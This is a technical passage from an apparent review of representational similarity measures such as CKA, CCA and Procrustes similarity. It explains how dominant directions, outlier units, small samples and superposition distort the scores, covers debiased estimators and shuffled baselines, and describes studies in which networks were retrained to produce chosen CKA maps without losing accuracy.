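The examples above are artificial. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) used trained networks to test whether similarity scores respond to how a layer divides work among its units. They trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, some in the ordinary way and some with an additional objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in a single digit. Both groups of 20 networks classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

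The scores did not reflect the difference. Average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 for both groups, and neither Procrustes similarity nor representational similarity analysis (which correlates two tables of distances between stimuli) showed a significant change. But a measure that compares how units group together by their responses dropped from 0.958 to 0.502. In the specialised networks, units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other. These networks were less accurate on heavily blurred images, at 0.282 compared with 0.318.

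Bertram and colleagues conclude that the two groups work through fundamentally different internal architectures, but some of their evidence is more modest. The overlap between the units that mattered for different digits, estimated from gradients, fell from 0.463 to 0.407 in one layer and did not change significantly in another. They compare networks trained on the same task, and they do not claim to have identified what causes the networks' behaviour.

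Their recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice are closer to the four-unit example. Well-chosen subsets of about 5% of the neurons reproduced most of the scores of the full population, and CKA stayed near its maximum even for random subsets. If small groups of neurons can each match the full population, two tasks could rely on separate groups and still receive a high score.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of score matters much less under some conditions. They consider two networks that solve the same difficult task with no more units than they need. They prove that if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's at two successive layers, the individual units must also match, up to rescaling. A common type of unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its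 response bends at zero. No linear map can remove that bend or move it to another direction, so if the two networks had bends along different directions, the mismatch would appear in the next layer.

The fraction of matching units is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose bends any network of that design needs to do the task equally well. If the task needs at least 128 units and the layer has 512, at least a quarter of them must match. Recognising handwritten digits is easy, so $m$ would be small and the guarantee weak for the networks of Bertram and colleagues. The theorem also does not cover two different tasks in one network. The tasks may arrange the same stimuli in the same way but use separate units, as in the four-unit example.

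The better defence of scores that ignore rotation is that they measure whether the layer arranges the stimuli alike under both tasks. If CKA is 1, the distances between stimuli are the same under both tasks, up to scale, so any classes that a linear classifier can separate in A's activations are also linearly separable in B's. The two tasks may need classifiers with different weights, and in the four-unit example a classifier trained under A would receive only zeros under B. Bertram and colleagues accept the scores as measures of how well a population's activity can be read out for a given set of stimuli. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) offers some support. Across the layers of models trained on one or two languages, linear CKA between parallel sentences correlated above 0.9 with how well a method could match each sentence to its translation. Like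 CKA, that method allowed for a rotation between the two languages.

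## High-variance directions, dominant inputs and small samples

Even when a researcher has matched the inputs properly and recorded the same layer under both tasks, the CKA score can depend on one or two directions out of hundreds, and those directions may have little to do with either task. The score also depends on the number of inputs. With a few hundred inputs, two unrelated layers can score above 0.5.

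### How much each direction counts

The formula for linear CKA in terms of principal components follows from the singular value decomposition. Substituting $X = U_X\Sigma_X V_X^\top$ into the Gram matrix gives

$$K = XX^\top = U_X\Sigma_X^2U_X^\top = \sum_i \lambda_X^i\, u_X^i (u_X^i)^\top .$$

The matrix $V_X$, which holds each component's direction across the units, cancels out. This is why rotating the units leaves the score unchanged. The other Gram matrix, $L$, breaks down in the same way. For any two patterns $u$ and $v$, multiplying the tables $uu^\top$ and $vv^\top$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives $\langle u, v\rangle^2$. Therefore, with $s_{ij}$ again standing for the dot product of $u_X^i$ and $u_Y^j$,

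$$\langle K, L\rangle = \sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,s_{ij}^2, \qquad \|K\|_F^2 = \sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2,$$

and dividing $\langle K, L\rangle$ by $\|K\|_F\|L\|_F$ produces the formula of Kornblith and colleagues. That formula weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so if both tasks contain the same two patterns and one has ten times the amplitude of the other, the stronger one has 10,000 times the influence on the score.

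This weighting can hide the directions that the tasks depend on. Take the earlier example in which tasks A and B share a strong pattern, 10a, and each has a weak private pattern, b or c. Now give each pattern its own unit. Unit 1 carries 10a under both tasks. Unit 2 carries b under A and is silent under B, while unit 3 carries c under B and is silent under A. The network takes its answer to A from the sign of unit 2 and its answer to B from the sign of unit 3. Removing unit 2 ruins A and leaves B intact, removing unit 3 does the reverse, and removing unit 1 harms neither task. The two tasks have no functional overlap in this layer, yet linear CKA is

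$$\frac{100\times 100}{100^2+1^2} \approx 0.9999.$$

The normalised overlap in feature space is also 0.9999, even though the two tasks share only the highest-variance direction. Their covariance matrices are diagonal, with variances of (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1).

The canonical correlation scores give different values because they treat amplitude differently. Let r be the ratio of the shared pattern's amplitude to that of the private patterns. The case above has r = 10.

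| Score | Formula | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 9 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | r/(r + 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1/2 while r² < 99, then 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | r⁴/(r⁴ + 1) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

CCA ignores amplitude, while PWCCA's weights grow in proportion to it. Linear CKA multiplies two variances, so it depends on the fourth power of the amplitude and reaches 0.99 at an amplitude ratio r of 3. SVCCA jumps from 0.50 to 1.00 when r passes 9.95, where the private patterns fall below 1% of the variance. None of these scores comes near 0, the correct value for this layer.

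### Dominant inputs

A few inputs alone can create a dominant direction. The evidence comes from comparing layers within one network on one task. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports linear CKA between every pair of layers in image classifiers. In very wide or very deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers scored highly with one another. These layers formed a bright square on the heatmap, which the paper calls the block structure. They shared a first principal component that explained a large fraction of their variance, and deleting it nearly eliminated the block. Each layer still applied a nonlinear transformation to its input, so none merely copied the layer before it.

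In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the shared component to a small group of images. They measured how far each test image lies along the first principal component, and a few images had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three runs they examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

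Solid blue images activated the blue-preferring network even more strongly than the photographs did, confirming that colour was responsible. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the block. Nguyen and colleagues could also remove it by penalising the dominant component during training, without harming performance on new images. So, at least in those networks, the direction that governed the CKA scores was not necessary for the task.

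The same problem can arise when two tasks use the same images. If blue images dominate the layer under both task cues, the first component is nearly identical in the two activation matrices, and CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two first components, regardless of how the cue changes the rest of the layer. A simple check is to recompute the score without the images that lie furthest along the first component. Researchers have also deliberately changed CKA scores by moving the activations of a single input.

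Changing the kernel helps only if the new kernel limits the influence of distant inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that Gaussian and cosine kernels also responded to the dominant images, though less strongly than the linear kernel. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) used a kernel that compares each input only with its nearest neighbours, and the block of similar layers in a 50-layer image classifier disappeared.

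### Outlier units in language models

Transformers often have a few units whose activations are far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called these units rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*, a study of four language models with 768 units per layer. In the last layer of one of the models, XLNet, one unit had a mean activation of 180, while the other units averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

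They used cosine similarity, the dot product of two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths, rather than CKA. They computed it for 500,000 pairs of words, with and without the unit that contributed most to it. In XLNet's last layer, the similarities without that unit explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original similarities, so one unit out of 768 largely determined which words counted as alike. Centring the activations before calculating CKA would remove the high mean of such units but not their variance, which was also disproportionately large.

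Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the models depended on the same units. In each of the last four layers, they set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The units that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the models' predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in the last layer of BERT, another of the four models. Activity in the rogue units correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. Two tasks that present the same sentence under different cues would share word positions and punctuation, so they could get a high CKA for reasons unrelated to either task.

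A single token position can distort similarity scores, just as a single unit can. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) at first averaged each model's activations over all the tokens of an input. Almost any two words then had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, because the very large activations at the first token dominated the averages. Leaving out the first token fixed this. Other researchers had already described such "massive activations" at fixed positions.

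Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. In the three-unit example, standardising reduces linear CKA from 0.9999 to 0.50. But it also gives a unit that carries only faint noise as much weight as any other, and it doesn't remove a dominant direction that is spread over many units.

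### Easy features and broad categories

A high-variance direction may belong to one of the tasks and still mislead us about the other. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary values. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard one, the exclusive-or of two inputs (true when exactly one of them is 1). Some networks learned to output one label that the two features predicted to different degrees, and others learned to output both features.

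Using representational similarity analysis, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature had activations very similar to those of networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature, even though the networks trained on both also represented the hard feature. They found a similar pattern with CKA. These comparisons are between separate networks, but they are closely relevant to the two-task question. A researcher who compared the two-task network with a single-task network for each feature could wrongly conclude that it had learned little about the hard one.

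Two networks that solve the same hard task may also represent its inputs differently. Hermann and Lampinen describe two ways for a pair of hidden units to compute exclusive-or. In one, the units compute "and" and "or". In the other, each unit detects one of the two input combinations that make exclusive-or true. The two solutions produce negatively correlated tables of distances between inputs, so networks that compute the same function can get a low similarity score.

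Their image experiments show how much the baseline matters. The average similarity was 0.41 between two networks trained to classify texture, 0.62 between two trained to classify shape, and 0.62 between two untrained networks. Networks trained on different tasks resembled each other less than they resembled untrained networks. A similarity of 0.4 between a texture network and a shape network would therefore be about the same as between two texture networks, but low compared with two shape networks.

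Broad categories produce dominant directions in a similar way. Given images of dogs, cars and boats, any competent classifier places the dogs near one another and far from the cars. Suppose ten such categories account for half of a layer's variance, spread evenly over nine directions, and differences between individual images account for the other half, spread evenly over 100 directions. If two layers agree perfectly on the categories and not at all on the individual images, linear CKA is about 0.92. The score is this high because each of the nine category directions has about 11 times the variance of each of the other 100, and linear CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance.

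*Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 challenge on representational alignment, documents the effect in separately trained vision models. On images from many categories, the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA, possibly because they encode only the category signal that every competent classifier learns. When the images were all of dog breeds, that broad signal disappeared and differences between model designs became visible. A researcher comparing two tasks in one network could likewise restrict the stimuli to one category, or subtract each category's mean activation before computing the score.

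The choice of images also changes which models score as similar. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 image sets. CKA varied most across sets for pairs of models with middling average scores, and little for pairs with very high or very low averages. A middling score from a single set of images is therefore the most likely to change with a new set.

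### When large directions deserve extra weight

Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting with evidence from trained networks. The first principal components of two image classifiers with different starting weights looked much alike, so large directions are to some extent reproducible. Distances between inputs, which depend mainly on those directions, have also been useful for other purposes, such as transferring the style of one image to another. The researchers also compared the Gram matrices of pairs of networks trained on the same ten classes, component by component. The matrices agreed in the largest components, and in the layer before the output the agreement covered about ten dimensions, one for each class.

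That last result suggests that the weighting works when the directions that count most in CKA, those with the highest variance, also carry the network's decision. This tends to happen near the output of a classifier, because training tends to make the differences between classes the largest source of variance there. In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper, and CKA between the later layers and the last layer was very high for more than half of the network. The accuracy of linear probes (classifiers trained on each layer's activations) stopped improving less than halfway through, so the high scores correctly identified layers that added nothing to accuracy.

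Weighting directions by their variance is harder to justify when variance does not match how much the network uses a direction, as with word position in XLNet or background colour in the image classifiers. A normalisation step between two layers can also cause this mismatch, because it rescales each unit before the next layer receives it. Deleting principal components and measuring the damage is the direct way to check for a mismatch.

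The answer also depends on whether the researcher wants to predict ablation damage or interference. Suppose training on task B adjusts the weights of a linear layer that reads the activations. One gradient step changes the layer's output on an input $x_A$ from task A by

$$-\eta \sum_{x_B} (x_A \cdot x_B)\, e_B,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e_B$ is the error on each input of B. The dot product $x_A \cdot x_B$ is largest when both inputs lie far along the same direction. In the three-unit example, training on B would change the weights that read the strong shared unit, and so disturb the output on A, even though removing that unit from the finished network harms neither task. Extra weight for large directions therefore makes more sense for predicting interference than for predicting ablation damage. This argument supports feature-space overlap, which is built from such dot products,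 better than CKA.

### Too few inputs

The second source of error is having too few inputs. CCA fails completely once a layer has as many units as there are inputs. A unit's centred responses to n inputs are n numbers that sum to zero, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. A layer with n − 1 or more units will usually span that whole space. Every response pattern in the other recording then lies in the layer's span, so every canonical correlation is 1, whatever the network computes.

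Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that if two activation matrices both have rank equal to the number of inputs, some invertible linear map turns one into the other, so any score unchanged by such maps must rate them as identical. SVCCA avoids this extreme case by discarding directions, but chance can still inflate its scores. If it keeps 300 directions from each of two unrelated recordings of 1,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation is still about 0.30 by chance.

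CKA also rises when there are many units and few inputs, because the activation vectors of different inputs are then nearly at right angles. The off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are therefore close to zero, while the diagonal entries, which are each vector's dot product with itself, are large and positive. Two unrelated layers then both have Gram matrices close to a multiple of the identity, so their CKA is close to 1.

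*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation of the expected CKA for random data, which reduces to $p/(p+n+1)$ when both layers have p units and there are n inputs. For two unrelated layers of 768 units, the expected CKA is 0.88 with 100 inputs, 0.43 with 1,000 and 0.07 with 10,000. Trained layers usually have lower chance levels than random data because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The chance level is $\sqrt{d_A d_B}/(n-1)$, from the earlier calculation for arbitrary pairings, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two layers.

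Anything that spreads a layer's variance more evenly therefore raises its chance level. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), ordinary CKA rose when researchers added random noise to language-model activations or shuffled the matching between inputs. The same effect can distort a plot of CKA against depth. If two tasks each use 20 effective dimensions in an early layer and 200 in a later one, the chance level with 1,000 inputs rises from 0.02 to 0.20, and the tasks can seem to converge even though their relation has not changed.

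Murphy and colleagues measured CKA between the layers of two image classifiers and recordings of human brain activity, using the same images for both. Shuffling the brain recordings, so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, hardly lowered ordinary CKA. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography, the shuffled and correctly matched data gave the same score.

Small samples and dominant directions can also combine to reverse a result. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of two language models. Linear CKA was 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions with random weights. A score based on shared nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit blames a few very large activation dimensions in the trained models, which can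 explain their low CKA scores. The untrained models probably scored high because the sample was small. The inputs came from 24 pairs of concepts, or 48 in all. If all 48 entered the calculation and the untrained models spread their variance over about 38 effective dimensions, the chance level would be 38/47, or 0.81. If one direction dominated each trained model, the chance level would be 1/47, or 0.02. Both sets of CKA scores may therefore contain no evidence of similarity.

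### Debiased estimators and shuffled baselines

The standard correction removes the diagonal of each Gram matrix. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The corrected measure of agreement is

$$\hat H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf 1}{n-2}+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

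The last two terms do the centring. Debiased CKA is $\hat H(K,L)$ divided by $\sqrt{\hat H(K,K)\,\hat H(L,L)}$, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that its average over all pairings of the inputs is zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$. That is about 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000, so small positive scores can be interpreted.

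In the brain comparison, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. For correctly matched recordings, it stayed slightly positive with functional MRI but fell to zero with magnetoencephalography. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the estimator to large datasets by computing $\hat H$ on batches of 256 inputs and averaging it across batches before dividing. The result converges to the same value for any batch size.

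Debiasing removes only chance agreement. With many inputs, it barely changes the 0.9999 in the three-unit example, because the shared pattern is real. The block structure also appeared in Nguyen and colleagues' debiased scores.

A researcher can also build the baseline from the data, and this works for any score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold $\tau$ and report

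$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.50, calibration changes an observed CKA of 0.60 to 0.20 and an observed CKA of 0.45 to 0. In simulations with unrelated random data, the raw scores rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

Shuffling tests only whether the two recordings are related at all. Two tasks with the same stimuli will nearly always pass, because their recordings are related if the layer keeps any information about the stimulus under both cues. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. Shuffling only within categories would give a stricter baseline for two tasks, since the threshold would then include any agreement that comes from the categories alone.

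### The best-matching layer

Many studies compute scores for every pair of layers and report the highest. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high even when no layers are related, and the excess grows with the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly applying the same shuffle to every layer, finding the maximum after each shuffle, and comparing the observed maximum with these. Anyone searching one network for the layer where two tasks overlap most faces the same problem.

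They used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence in overall geometry.

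Shi and colleagues dispute part of this. Layers differ in effective dimension, so their chance levels of CKA differ too. The threshold for the highest score over layer pairs tends to follow the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. In a family of models where that chance level grows quickly with size, calibration can reverse a trend without any change in the activations. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They consider it an open question whether models converge in overall geometry.

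Both studies compare separate networks. When comparing two tasks in one network, it is safer to choose the layers before looking at the scores and to use an estimator whose chance level is zero in every layer.

### Missing units and noisy training data

Recording too few units lowers CKA, whereas recording too few inputs raises it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, analyse what happens when a researcher records $Q_A$ units from one population and $Q_B$ from another. The debiased score is then approximately the true one multiplied by

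$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{d_A-1}{Q_A}\right)\left(1+\frac{d_B-1}{Q_B}\right)}}.$$

If both representations have 300 effective dimensions and the researcher records 200 units from each, two perfectly aligned populations score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for missing units as well as missing inputs. Missing units are a serious problem in neuroscience, where electrodes reach a small fraction of the cells, but researchers can avoid the problem in an artificial network by recording every unit. The formula assumes two independent samples of units, so it does not apply directly when someone records the same subset of one layer under two tasks.

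The training data also affect how alike two networks become. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on independent, noisy samples of the same task. They measured how well the nearest neighbours of an input in one network predict those in the other, a measure unrelated to CKA. For two-layer linear networks they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. When the number of training examples is $\alpha$ times the number of input dimensions and $\alpha > 1$, this correlation is

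$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}},$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance.

With equal signal and noise, the alignment $\rho$ is 0.80 at $\alpha$ = 5 and only 0.09 at $\alpha$ = 1.1. A separate formula for fewer examples than dimensions gives 0.17 at $\alpha$ = 0.5. Alignment is therefore lowest near the point where the network can only just fit every training example, including the noise. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks tested on real images, and stronger alignment did not always accompany better performance on new data. When each task has its own network, a low score between the networks may partly reflect noisy or scarce training data.

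### More features than units

Networks may represent more features than they have units, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature then has a direction of its own, but the directions cannot all be at right angles, so features overlap in the activations. If only a few features are active for any input, a later layer can still recover them. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out what this does to similarity scores. They write the activations as $y = Az$, where z is a list of n features and A is a matrix that compresses them into m units. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and many inputs, linear CKA between two networks with the same features depends only on their compression matrices:

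$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\|G_a\|_F\,\|G_b\|_F}, \qquad G = A^\top A .$$

When the two matrices are independent and random, the expected CKA is close to m/n for m much smaller than n. Two networks that compress the same 4,096 features into 512 units would have a CKA of only about 0.11. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found pairs of networks with partly different features that scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the pairs with identical features were more heavily compressed.

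Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Comparing these features instead of the raw activations restored the alignment. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that the same change also typically raised scores on measures that match units or predict one network's activations from another's.

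The same loss need not occur between two tasks in one layer. If the layer encodes each feature along the same direction under both tasks, $G_a$ and $G_b$ are equal, and tasks that activate the same features alike have a CKA of 1. But superposition can make different tasks look related when a researcher measures feature-space overlap. Suppose each task activates $l$ features that the other does not, and each feature has a random direction among $m$ units. The expected overlap is roughly $l/(m+l+1)$, which is about 0.50 for 512 features per task in 512 units and 0.09 for 50 features per task. The tasks do share directions, since deleting those that task A uses most would also delete part of what task B uses. But deleting A's features one at a time, with a method that leaves the other features intact, would not harm B.

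## Changing the score while the network's behaviour stays the same

One or two directions can determine a CKA score, so someone who controls a network can change the score by altering only those directions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated how much the score can change this way and then changed it in trained networks. Each comparison used a single task. Some compared a layer with an altered copy of itself, and others compared the layers of one network with each other.

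### Moving part of the data

Take the centred activations X of one layer on n inputs and make a copy. Leave a fraction ρ of the copy's rows where they are, and add the same vector $cv$ to all the others, where $v$ has length 1 and c is the distance moved. Davari and colleagues prove that as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}.$$

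Here $m_S$ is the mean of the unmoved rows, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all the original rows, and $d$ is the participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, which also sets CKA's chance level.

In the proof, the centred copy is $X + c\,zv^\top$, where $z$ has the entry $\rho$ for each moved row and $-(1-\rho)$ for each unmoved one. When $c$ is large, the term $c^2zz^\top$ dominates the copy's Gram matrix, so CKA measures how well the original Gram matrix agrees with the division of inputs into moved and unmoved. This term does not contain the direction $v$, so it does not matter which way the rows move.

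The limit is low when the division between moved and unmoved inputs has little to do with how the layer originally arranged its inputs. But if the layer already grouped its inputs into two tight clusters and one whole cluster moves, the limit is 1, because that division was the main pattern before the move.

Moving a single input is the extreme case. The formula gives the same answer whichever of the two groups we treat as unmoved, so we can set ρ to 1/n. Say there are 10,000 inputs, the participation ratio is 25, and the moved input started at an average distance from the mean. The limit is then 0.0001 × 1 × 5 = 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 rows are identical in the two matrices.

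The distance the input must move also matters. The table gives scores for a layer's responses to 10,000 inputs, with variance spread evenly over 25 directions. The input moves along a direction the layer does not otherwise use, and distance is measured in units of the root-mean-square length of the original rows.

| Distance moved | Linear CKA, one input moved | Linear CKA, random half moved | SVCCA (99% of variance), random half moved | Mean CCA, either case |
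|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A single input must move about 100 times the usual length to bring CKA down to 0.2, but if half of the inputs move, twice the usual length is enough. A moderate shift in a large group of inputs can therefore change the score without any extreme outlier.

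Such a shift need not affect the network's output. If $v$ is at right angles to the weight vector of every unit in the next layer, that layer receives the same signal. Davari and colleagues also show that when a flat boundary separates the moved inputs from the unmoved ones, one can choose $v$ so that the boundary still separates them with the same margin, however large the shift is.

### Experiments with shifted activations

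Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes, with the centres 1.1 cube-widths apart, and moved the second cloud in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for these clouds.

Kernel CKA also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was 0.5 or 1 times the median distance between points. It did not change at 0.2 times the median. Points in such a cloud are nearly equally far apart, and at that bandwidth the kernel gives any two of them a similarity of about 0.000004. The Gram matrix is then almost the identity whatever the data, so the unchanged score is probably not a sign of robustness.

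They next used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output, and it got about 91% of them right. They then shifted the activations of all the images in one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped towards 0, though the same classifier still got over 90% right on both. Shifting the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but only when they were moved much further.

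Multiplying artificial activations by a random invertible matrix also lowered CKA, which dropped to 0 even when the matrix had small entries. Whether this is a fault depends on which side one takes in the earlier disagreement about invertible maps. The class-shift experiment is harder to dismiss, because it leaves the arrangement within each group intact and the same classifier works on both versions.

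### Training a network to produce chosen scores

The shifts above were edits to recorded activations. Davari and colleagues also retrained whole networks to produce the CKA scores they wanted. They started with the network's CKA map, the table M of scores between every pair of its layers, and picked a target map. Retraining then minimised

$$L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\!\left(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right).$$

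The first term penalises departures from the original network's outputs, and the second penalises departures from the target map. The researchers adjusted λ during training, lowering it whenever validation accuracy fell too far. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three targets. The last column is for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Target map | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, kernel CKA (σ = 0.8 × median) | Vision transformer |
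|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no target | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Raising the scores lowered accuracy by at most half a point. Making all layers dissimilar sometimes lowered it more. Besides the 3.5 points lost by the vision transformer, accuracy dropped to 81.7% with kernel CKA at a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance. The claim that the score can change while behaviour stays the same is therefore best supported for linear CKA in the convolutional network. That network's accuracy on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions was also nearly unchanged, at 65.5% to 66.0% for the three altered versions and 66.0% for the original.

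The target map can be quite arbitrary. Davari and colleagues used maps shaped like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. The retrained networks approximated each map and had accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. The researchers also retrained wide versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, whose maps contained the block of similar layers discussed earlier. Afterwards, the maps nearly matched that of a thin network. The wide networks' accuracies were 93.2% to 94.1%, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% before retraining. The new maps persisted when the researchers fed the networks microscope images of lymph nodes, a kind of image they had not been trained on.

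Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer's activations along their top two principal components for the network trained to make all its layers similar. The activations for a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, and training produced it without any instruction on how to change the scores.

High scores can also arise without manipulation. The same researchers compared a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. The early layers of these networks had high CKA with one another, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful to a linear probe.

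### Raising the score of random noise

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them to maximise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, measured by linear CKA, Procrustes similarity or linear regression. They stopped when the score was near 1, then examined what the numbers contained.

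Synthetic data optimised for high CKA with neural recordings sometimes encoded less task information than the recordings did. In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to report either the colour or the direction of motion. The optimised data reached a CKA near 1, but a linear classifier could not tell which of the two a monkey was attending to as well as it could from the recordings. Since the poorly decoded variable is the task itself, this result is the closest to a two-task comparison, though it concerns synthetic data matched to a brain and not one network's activity under two cues.

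No single threshold marked a good score. The optimised data had to score from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, before it encoded the task nearly as well as recordings from the prefrontal cortex. For Procrustes similarity, the threshold was above 0.5 with one set of recordings and above 0.8 with another.

The optimisation captured the principal components roughly from highest variance to lowest, and CKA was already high before it captured the weaker ones. Cloos and colleagues derived that replacing component $k$ with noise of the same variance gives a CKA with the original of about $\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$, whereas the cosine form of Procrustes similarity is about $\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i/\sum_i\lambda_i$. With two components holding 90% and 10% of the variance, losing the weaker one lowers CKA to 0.99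 and the Procrustes cosine to 0.90. When they optimised both scores at once, a high Procrustes score required a high CKA, but Procrustes scores varied widely when CKA was high. Procrustes similarity is therefore the stricter measure, at least for the recordings they used.

### Canonical correlation scores

Cloos and colleagues tested no CCA score, and Davari and colleagues manipulated only CKA. The theorem's shift barely affects ordinary CCA. If the shift follows an unused direction, the altered copy still contains every response pattern of the original, so all the correlations stay at 1. If it follows a direction the layer uses, only one of the p correlations can fall, so the mean is at least 1 − 1/p.

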